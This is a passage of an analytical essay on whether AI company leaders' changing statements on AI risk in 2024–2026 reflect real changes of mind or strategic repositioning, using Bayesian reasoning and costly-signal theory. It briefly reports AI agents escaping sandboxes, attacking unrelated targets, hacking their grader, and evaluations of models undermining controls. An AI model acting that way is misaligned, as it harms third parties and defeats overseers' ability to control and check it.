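The builders' interests differ from everyone else's. A founder might gain wealth, power and a place in history as well as a longer life. If the good outcome has a *g* of 3 for her and 0.25 for an ordinary member of the public, she breaks even at a risk of 75% and he does at 20%. At any risk between 20% and 75%, it is rational for her to take a gamble that is bad for him. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

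Some builders may not agree that human extinction scores 0. In an account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Google's co-founder Larry Page told Musk that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". If a builder scored a world of machines without people as 0.5, then with a *g* of 0.25 she should accept a risk of up to 33% instead of 20%. Most of the people who would die would reject her reason for accepting the higher risk.

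Defenders of the AI companies can reply that nobody asks every citizen before building a power station or selling cars, and that requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block any new technology. Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as those who will die next year of diseases that AI might have cured. These are good arguments against requiring unanimous consent, but they don't show that a company may decide for everyone, because democracies can already approve risks that some citizens reject. Governments license power stations and set safety standards for cars, and voters can replace those governments.

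A lab that really does lower the total risk can better defend itself by saying that it is reducing a danger others have already created, rather than imposing a new one, much as nobody needs a neighbour's permission to help put out a fire in her house. But the people at risk are entitled to ask whether the lab is reducing the danger or adding to it. An AI company that answers that question itself is judging its own case, with a great deal of money at stake.

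Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point against Amodei. He agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November proposals partly answer him. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, and a government that can block both a model's release and its use within the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

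Until governments have that power, the companies are still deciding for everyone else. About three-quarters of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted the companies to slow down or pause. People in other countries face the same risk and have even less say, because they can't vote for the American government that would do the blocking.

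## How leaders' stated views have changed since 2023

In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI down, but he now wants laws that would slow it. Altman wrote in June 2025 that people were about to find out how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, and in November 2026 he asked for limits on how far it may go. Both men's views can still be coherent over time if new evidence or argument explains the change, though a bigger change needs stronger evidence.

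### How much evidence a change of mind needs

Suppose Greta, another imaginary chief executive, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A year later she says 2%, which makes her odds 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Her odds have fallen by a factor of 49 ÷ 4, or 12.25. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, that change is justified only if she has seen evidence that was about 12 times more likely to appear if AI is not that dangerous than if it is.

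A good test for hidden aims in AI systems might give Greta enough evidence to lower her estimate of the chance that the danger is high from 20% to 2%. A clean result would do so if the test came out clean 98% of the time when the danger is low and only 8% of the time when it is high, because that result would be 12.25 times as likely in the first case. An uneventful year is much weaker evidence. If she thinks such a year is certain when the danger is low and 95% likely when it is high, one lowers her estimate only to about 19%, and she would need nearly 50 in a row to reach 2%. Someone who becomes more alarmed, going from 2% to 20%, likewise needs evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the danger is high as if it is low.

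Greta also can't plan to become calmer. Before she runs the test, she should expect a clean result with a probability of 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 98%, or 80%. A clean result would lower her estimate to 2%, and a bad one would raise it to 92%. Her average future estimate is therefore 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 92%, or 20%, which is the same as her current estimate. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this kind in 1984 and called it the **reflection principle**. Under this rule, if Greta were sure that her estimate would be 2% next year, it should be 2% today.

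The principle that people should adopt now the views they expect to hold later has exceptions. Someone who knows that three drinks will make her confident she can drive home safely shouldn't be that confident while sober. For the same reason, a founder shouldn't become more optimistic about AI now just because she expects wealth to make her so.

Altman has never published a number like Greta's, so it is often unclear whether his estimate of the risk has changed. He may have changed his mind about which danger matters most, or he may just have talked more about something else, which he could do without new evidence or any change in his beliefs.

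### Altman's softer tone

In February 2023 Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world". He sounded very different in January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated him. VentureBeat quotes him as saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "change the world much less than we all think", and that people would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to their lives.

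Taken literally, these remarks mean he expects AI to have a smaller effect overall, so his promises should shrink along with his warnings. But he also said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. OpenAI's charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and it is hard to see how such a system could leave most jobs alone. If he meant something weaker, such as a model somewhat better than the previous year's, his claim was modest and had no bearing on superintelligence. He expected calm because progress would be "surprisingly continuous", with a better model every year. That is a reason to expect fewer shocks, but many small steps can still add up to an enormous change.

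By June 2025, Altman expected AI to have a much larger effect than he had described at Davos. In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thought the decade would probably be wildly different from any earlier time, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He offered some evidence, mentioning scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive.

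His treatment of danger is harder to interpret. He listed solving alignment as the first step on what might be the best path forward, so his promise was conditional. But his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, whereas in 2015 he had compared the danger to people washing bacteria off their hands. Both examples involve a system with the wrong goal, but the feed only wastes people's time, while the system in the 2015 comparison would kill them.

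The second step was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman admitted that some things would then "go really wrong", but he trusted society to learn and adapt. Society can learn only from mistakes that people survive, so his plan needs the first step to deal with every risk of extinction. He gave no sign that he thought this risk had shrunk. In a podcast the same year, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists asking "what have we done?"

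On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect had written about fears that AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). In a post that day, Altman called the fear and anxiety about AI "justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

He was most worried about a struggle over who controls AI. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", by which he meant the ambition to be the one who controls it. He wanted the democratic process to stay more powerful than companies. In 2015 he had mostly feared what a machine might do to people, which is a different risk, though both could be real.

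Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* objects that the heads of AI companies spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that the public could hardly be expected to stay calm once it believed them. That is a fair complaint if Altman was surprised by the reaction, but it doesn't show that his beliefs had changed. Someone can think a danger is grave and also think that heated language makes violence more likely. Altman was also writing hours after an attack on his home, which is a reason not to read too much into his exact wording.

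Two weeks later Altman set out OpenAI's aims in *Our principles* (2026). He promised prosperity for everyone and warned that a handful of companies might control superintelligence. He also warned that very capable models might help someone create a new pathogen, and that society would need to use AI to defend itself against cyberattacks. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* found the language much softer than in the June 2025 post, with AGI mentioned only in passing.

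Altman also wrote, "Like the present, the future won't be all bad or all good." He probably meant only that life will have its troubles, since the same document commits OpenAI to preventing "catastrophic harm". Taken literally, though, the sentence rules out extinction, whereas in January 2023 he had described the bad case as "lights out". That would be a bigger drop than Greta's and would need stronger evidence than hers.

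OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in full in 2019, and Altman admitted in the principles that this worry was "misplaced". He also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, and said he could imagine periods when it would have to give people less freedom to keep society safer. That fits van Fraassen's principle, since someone who thinks a change is possible but not certain should say so and wait for the evidence.

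### An admission of error about jobs

Altman has been much clearer about being wrong about jobs. In 2023 he told *The Atlantic* that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In 2026 he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had. "My intuitions were just off," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*. He added that he was delighted to be wrong, that he now understood better why those losses hadn't happened, and that the risk might still be real.

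He told his audience what he had expected and what had happened instead. Anyone can check his account of what happened against employment figures. He has never said anything similar about extinction. He could hardly have the same kind of evidence, because people who expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe do not expect one before superintelligence exists, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence against their view.

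This admission leaves out Altman's remark at Davos in 2024 that AGI would change jobs "much less than we all think", which sounds like the view he arrived at two years later. He may have been speaking of a longer period at Davos, or he may have gone back to expecting large job losses in between. The Davos forecast also can't be checked, because he didn't specify how much change people expected.

### From "hugely positive" to limits on superintelligence

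Altman was already discussing a slowdown before the summer's alarms. On 8 June 2026, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything "would be dangerous" and that the world should be able to slow the most advanced development when needed. In the same plan, they made building an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals, because they thought people would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

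Altman used to think of superintelligence as a distant dream, but in late July he told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised that word for the point when machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman expected the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The podcast appeared about a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though he may have recorded it earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that in Altman's gradual version of the singularity, each new ability could count as another sign that it has arrived. That makes it hard to say what would show him to be wrong.

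By 15 September Altman sounded worried. He told an audience at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference, that "the world is right to be afraid". The remark, which made headlines, referred to the fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...* (2026) shows he had also discussed this fear in August. But at Dreamforce he ranked a second danger, "a loss of control accident", equally with the first, and he called the Hugging Face breach the worst accident OpenAI had seen.

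When his host asked why all this was happening now, Altman said that models had come further and faster than people expected. Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, reports that Altman's examples were complicated software and proofs of Millennium Prize problems. Unexpected progress is the right sort of reason to revise an estimate, but Altman himself may not have been surprised. In a June 2025 post, he had predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", so a proof that confirmed this gave him little reason to change his forecast. The breach is a better reason, since nothing in the post had prepared readers for it.

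Three weeks later his emphasis shifted again. He told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI because of its benefits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. This needn't conflict with what he said at Dreamforce, since people accept some road deaths but would still refuse a technology that might kill everyone.

By early November he was arguing that people should always control the future (Free Press Journal, *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*). Later that month Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the case at length in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.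 They want AI companies to agree on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. The companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This is a strong statement of what they value, but someone could make it whether they put the risk of losing control at 1% or 50%, so it does not show that their estimate has risen.

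The kind of risk leaders describe did change. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In June 2025, Altman's plan was to solve alignment and then distribute superintelligence as cheaply as possible. If the new argument is right, solving alignment is not enough to make that distribution safe.

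The argument is good, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened in 2026, and Suleyman had raised much the same problem a year earlier. But an old argument can still persuade someone late, especially after his own company's models have escaped from a test. Landymore notes that Altman also recalled OpenAI's decision to pause training in September after a model got out of its sandbox.

| Date | Altman's statement | Danger he named | What changed |
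|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI will change the world less than people think | None in these remarks | AI's expected effect, or only what he meant by AGI |
| June 2025 | The takeoff has started | Misalignment, concentrated power, lost jobs | Larger expected effect, less emphasis on danger |
| 10 April 2026 | Fear of AI is justified | A struggle to control AGI | Kind of risk |
| 26 April 2026 | The future won't be all bad or all good | Concentrated power, pathogens, cyberattacks | Probably only emphasis |
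| June 2026 | The world should be able to slow development | Automating everything | Emphasis, towards caution |
| July 2026 | We are in the singularity | None in these remarks | Timing, and emphasis on benefits |
| September 2026 | The world is right to be afraid | Concentrated power and a loss-of-control accident | Emphasis, towards danger |
| October 2026 | The world should accept some harm | Unspecified harm | Emphasis on benefits |
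| 30 November 2026 | Superintelligence needs limits | Aligned AI too clever to control | Kind of risk |

Altman replaced warnings with promises in 2024 and 2025 as OpenAI grew, but by the end of 2026 he was warning again. He changed direction three times between June and October 2026. An honest estimate of risk can rise or fall, but most of these reversals are easier to explain as changes of subject than as changes in how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

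### Amodei on slowing down

Amodei's change of mind is easier to judge because he has explained it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that when people proposed pausing or slowing AI in 2023, he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI felt to him like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

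Amodei kept to this view for some time. In his January 2026 essay on risk, he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two Hobbits try to hurry into action before an army cuts down his forest. That same month, Amodei was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the dangerous period.

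By September he was also calling for **pacing**, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Two developments had convinced him.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

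The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

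Amodei could change his mind about slowing down without changing his estimate of the risk. Suppose he put the risk of extinction at 20% in both 2023 and 2026. Suppose also that a year spent studying the weaker models of 2023 would have cut that risk by a fiftieth, or 0.4 percentage points, while a year with the models of 2026 would cut it by a quarter, or 5 points. On Bostrom's figures, a year's delay makes sense only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points, so it would have been a mistake in 2023 but justified in 2026. Amodei argues along these lines, calling today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and saying he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

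But much of this was foreseeable. Altman had described recursive self-improvement in 2015, and in January 2026 Amodei had raised the possibility of powerful AI by about 2027. By van Fraassen's principle, Amodei should already have allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, so only progress that came sooner or faster than he expected should have changed his view. He could also have predicted in 2023 that models would eventually be worth slowing down to study. The coherent position in 2023 was to say "not yet" and plan to slow down later. He had part of that plan, since he told the Senate in July 2023 that AI needed regulation.

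The Hugging Face incident was harder to predict, but people disagree about what it shows. If such a breach is twice as likely if AI is heading for disaster as if it isn't, someone who put the chance of disaster at 25% should raise it to 40%. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. If he is right, badly run companies would have had such a breach either way, and nobody's estimate should change much. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes one company's poor engineering a less convincing explanation. He has not published a new figure, so we can't tell how much the incident changed his estimate.

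One of his reasons for pacing is hard to reconcile with his account of 2023. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate. Legislators could have used that time in 2023 too, even though the models were primitive. He may have thought the benefit too small to justify a delay by itself, but it is an answer to the question of what anyone would have done with the time.

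His reversal also has limits. In November Amodei still rejected a pause, and Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). He also did not scale back his promises when he became more worried. He opened the September essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If pacing gains the year or two he hopes for, some of those cures will presumably come later, though a delay of that length could still fit within his range.

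## Telling a change of mind from strategic repositioning

In a *strategic repositioning*, a leader changes what he says because the new message serves him better, while his beliefs stay the same. Amodei gave reasons in September 2026 for wanting AI to slow down, but a leader who was only repositioning would have given reasons too. Outsiders can't see beliefs, but they can ask five questions whose answers tend to differ between a change of mind and a repositioning.

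| Question | More likely after a change of mind | More likely in a repositioning |
|---|---|---|
| Does he name the evidence? | He says what he expected and what happened instead | He presents the new view as if he had always held it |
| Did he change after new evidence or after a new incentive? | He speaks soon after a discovery or accident, even at an awkward time | He speaks just before a share sale, an election or a new law |
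| Do related beliefs and policies change too? | His forecasts, spending and lobbying shift as well | Only his speeches change |
| Does he say the same in private? | Internal documents and colleagues' accounts match | His staff hear something else |
| Does he give anything up? | He accepts a loss he could have avoided | The new message is free, or pays |

Some of these questions are more useful than others. Citing evidence for a change of mind is easy, so failing to do it counts against a leader, but doing it counts only slightly in his favour. What a leader says in private would settle many cases, but the public usually learns of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. A sacrifice is the hardest to fake, but it can still mislead.

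### When a sacrifice is evidence

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in 1973, with education as his main example. Employers can't easily tell which applicants are able. Suppose graduates earn $80,000 more over their careers than other workers. A degree costs an able student $50,000 in fees and effort and a less able student $110,000, because he has to work much harder to pass. The able student gains $30,000 by enrolling and the less able one would lose $30,000, so only the able enrol. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, even if it taught the students nothing.

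The degree is informative because the less able student would be worse off getting it, not simply because it is expensive. If graduates earned an extra $150,000, both students would enrol, and employers could no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that delays its next model. Suppose the delay costs $3 billion in lost sales but earns goodwill worth $2 billion from customers, staff and legislators. A company that believes its own warnings would also value the lower risk of catastrophe at $2 billion.

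| | Worried company | Unworried company |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Goodwill | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Value it puts on lower risk | +$2 billion | 0 |
| **Net result** | **+$1 billion** | **−$1 billion** |

Only the worried company would delay. But if the goodwill were worth $4 billion, the unworried company would delay too, because it would come out $1 billion ahead. So to judge a sacrifice, we need to know what the company got in return.

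### Evidence and incentive in the same month

It is hard to tell whether Amodei was responding to evidence or to pressure, because both came at about the same time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR published an investigation of the incident on 26 August. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, which cites METR's investigation.

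Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Congress was already alarmed. He reported that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and the midterm elections were 51 days away.

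The break-in therefore gave Amodei a reason to fear AI and also a reason to look responsible. These reasons will often arise together, since an accident that frightens the head of an AI company is likely to frighten legislators too. Suppose that in a quiet year 20% of leaders who believe in the danger would call for a slowdown, and 2% of those who don't. A believer would then be ten times as likely as an unbeliever to make such a call. After a frightening accident, with an election coming, perhaps 80% of each group would make it, so it wouldn't help us distinguish believers from unbelievers.

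For this reason, Altman's statement in June that the world should be able to slow AI down is better evidence of his beliefs than his agreement with Amodei in September. He made the June statement before the break-in, when he had less to gain from saying so.

### The agreement of 12 September

According to Berkowitz, the heads of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, quoted it and commented, "Dario is right." At 12:30 Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

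Musk had signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, so he was returning to a position he had once held, although Berkowitz wrote that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. In his three words, he did not mention anything that his own company would delay. Three days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) appeared beside a headline about Musk living in a trailer to oversee his AI company's biggest expansion yet. This does not prove bad faith, since a company can add computers to serve its customers without training models any faster, but it is not what one would expect from a man who had just decided to slow down.

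Hassabis did not commit Google to anything either. Altman went further, calling Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow it (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that it had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment first and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

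Altman gave that interview on the Friday, a day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not simply copying his rival. Postponing a share sale looks like a real sacrifice, because OpenAI needs enormous sums to build data centres. But *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes a lengthening wait, which suggests that the sale was already slipping. A company might also postpone a sale because nervous investors would pay less, and the delay does not by itself slow AI development.

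### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chaired the president's council on science and technology, proposed his own test that Saturday night. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". If they did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

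Sacks was asking for a sign of sincerity that is hard to fake, but a company's refusal to slow down alone is weaker evidence of insincerity than he thought. Suppose that half of the companies calling for a coordinated slowdown are sincere. A sincere company might slow down alone only 30% of the time, because it fears losing to a careless rival, and an insincere one might do so 5% of the time. If a company does slow down alone, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to about 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 42%.

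Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Sacks also told the companies to stop seeking an exemption from it "so you can form a cartel", although his own suggestion might require one. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support. Altman sided with Sacks, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before acting on safety, which made it hard for OpenAI to use the lack of a law as an excuse later.

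Sacks wanted to rely on market pressure and product liability rather than an approval process. Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product, which works well for something like a faulty toaster. But it could not compensate anyone after extinction, and it would do less to deter the kind of attack Amodei feared, because such an attack could cause more damage than a company could pay for.

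Sacks doubted that there was much to fear, saying that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The resignation came at a good time for anyone who wanted new rules, but that alone does not show that somebody arranged it.

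### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei acted on one part of his plan without waiting for the government. He committed Anthropic to admitting **embedded evaluators**, outside experts who would work inside the company and check whether it was keeping its safety promises. They would have roughly the access of an employee, including desks, badges and company laptops. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's share is large for a safety programme, but only about 1.2% of the $81 billion the company raised from its share sale in November.

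In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company said evaluators should not own its shares and should publish their conclusions.

Karpf expects this arrangement to fail, even though he believes Amodei is sincere. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If the AI companies pay them well, they will depend on those companies, and if they earn a fifth of what the companies' employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

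Both sides can cite METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers go faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied in a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne. White declined to hand over the full version and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

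Karpf could reasonably say that a bank would not get to edit its supervisor's report. But METR's report still helps with the question about private speech. Amodei had told the public that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Amodei's first reason for slowing down therefore broadly matches what outsiders found inside the company.

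Even this finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, would alarm a reader worried about safety but might attract an investor. METR published it on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

OpenAI's version of the plan was narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with access only to what it needs to answer the agreed questions. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

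Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different, weaker promise that companies had made in an agreement with the White House. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who agreed that the programme fell far short.

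The terms do give honest evaluators some protection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may address part of Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired. Still, Altman delivered less in November than he promised in September. The gap will look like caution if the pilot grows into what he promised, but if it ends after four months, he will have gained goodwill from a pledge he did not fully keep.

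### Delays, and what they cost

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay.

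That makes the delay more informative than OpenAI's. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and delayed it again in September after another model got out. Altman deserves credit for the August pause, which came before the leaders' agreement. But a company whose models keep escaping has to repair its defences whether or not its leaders fear extinction.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. The delay looks much smaller compared with the speed of progress. Even if it had stopped all improvement for six weeks, which it surely didn't, working at twice the old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce what used to take 92 weeks.

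Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, so the delay may not have caused the rise. But if investors were partly rewarding Anthropic for looking responsible, then an unworried company might have delayed too, like the second company in the example. The timing also protected Anthropic, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, when the company had already raised its $81 billion and buyers could no longer pay the company less.

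The six-week delay would be a stronger signal if outsiders could confirm that Anthropic had otherwise been ready to start in November. Companies also postpone training because computers arrive late or code doesn't work. An evaluator with employee-like access could check whether Anthropic had been ready.

Landymore noted Amodei's admission that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) gives the range he wants in law as 60 to 90 days. A company that trained four such models a year would wait 56 days in total under the voluntary rule and at least 240 under the law he wants. One would expect this gap from someone who is willing to slow down a lot if everybody does but only a little alone, and also from someone who knows that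 the law may never pass.

Amodei has argued that, in competition between countries, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, pacing is a good policy because rivals can agree to it without losing much. For the same reason, agreeing to it is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

### What continued

Karpf's sharpest remark was that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead on 19 November with the largest public offering on record, while OpenAI waited. On this one point Altman did better than Amodei, although Karpf trusts Amodei more. Selling shares does not contradict a call for pacing, since a careful laboratory also needs money. But the offering gave Anthropic thousands of new owners who will want growth, which may make it harder for the company to accept the next delay.

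New models also kept arriving, and by the end of November customers could use Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In September Amodei had said that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress would still seem fast, so these releases are consistent with what he said. But he gave no figure for how fast is too fast. METR's estimate could now provide one. If Anthropic's models are improving three times as fast by late 2027, nobody could sensibly say that the company had paced itself.

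Anthropic's lobbying is the best evidence of whether its policies changed along with Amodei's speech. In October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The table compares the leaked draft with what Amodei asked for in his second essay six weeks later.

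| Subject | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Would need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license, should test models |
| Blocking a model | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Also if its capabilities pass a threshold and safety has not kept up |
| State laws | Would override some of them | States should be free to go further in most areas |

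Amodei moved towards the critics on all three subjects. If the leaked draft had become law, the gap between his September essay and Anthropic's lobbying would have been good evidence of repositioning. The revision counts in his favour, but it came after the draft leaked and advocates complained. He may have found their arguments persuasive or wanted the complaints to stop. The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support in private would be better evidence than either document.

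### The softer messages of 2024 and 2025

The same five questions apply to leaders who became less alarmed. In June 2025, Musk said he was building AI because it would happen with or without him. But he could have said the same when he signed the pause letter in 2023, since he did not expect anyone to agree to the pause. The main difference was that he now owned a large AI company, so his change of position followed his incentive.

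Amodei's hopeful essay of October 2024 hardly counts as a change of mind. Its vision of cured diseases may have helped Anthropic attract the investors it needed that year. But Amodei did not claim that the risk had fallen, so he did not need evidence that it had.

Altman does worse, because he offered no finding in alignment research that would justify dropping the subject of extinction. At Davos he gave steady progress as his reason for expecting calm, but steady progress would not make superintelligence safer. The funding round that followed his optimistic essay of September 2024 is only weak evidence of an incentive, because OpenAI raised money so often.

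OpenAI's policy did change with Altman's tone. He asked the Senate for AI licensing in May 2023, and the company fought California's AI safety bill the following year. This may reflect a real change of mind, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to oppose the bill and might have done so even if Altman's views had not changed. A company's policies are good evidence of its leader's beliefs only when they go against the company's interest, as a costly delay does.

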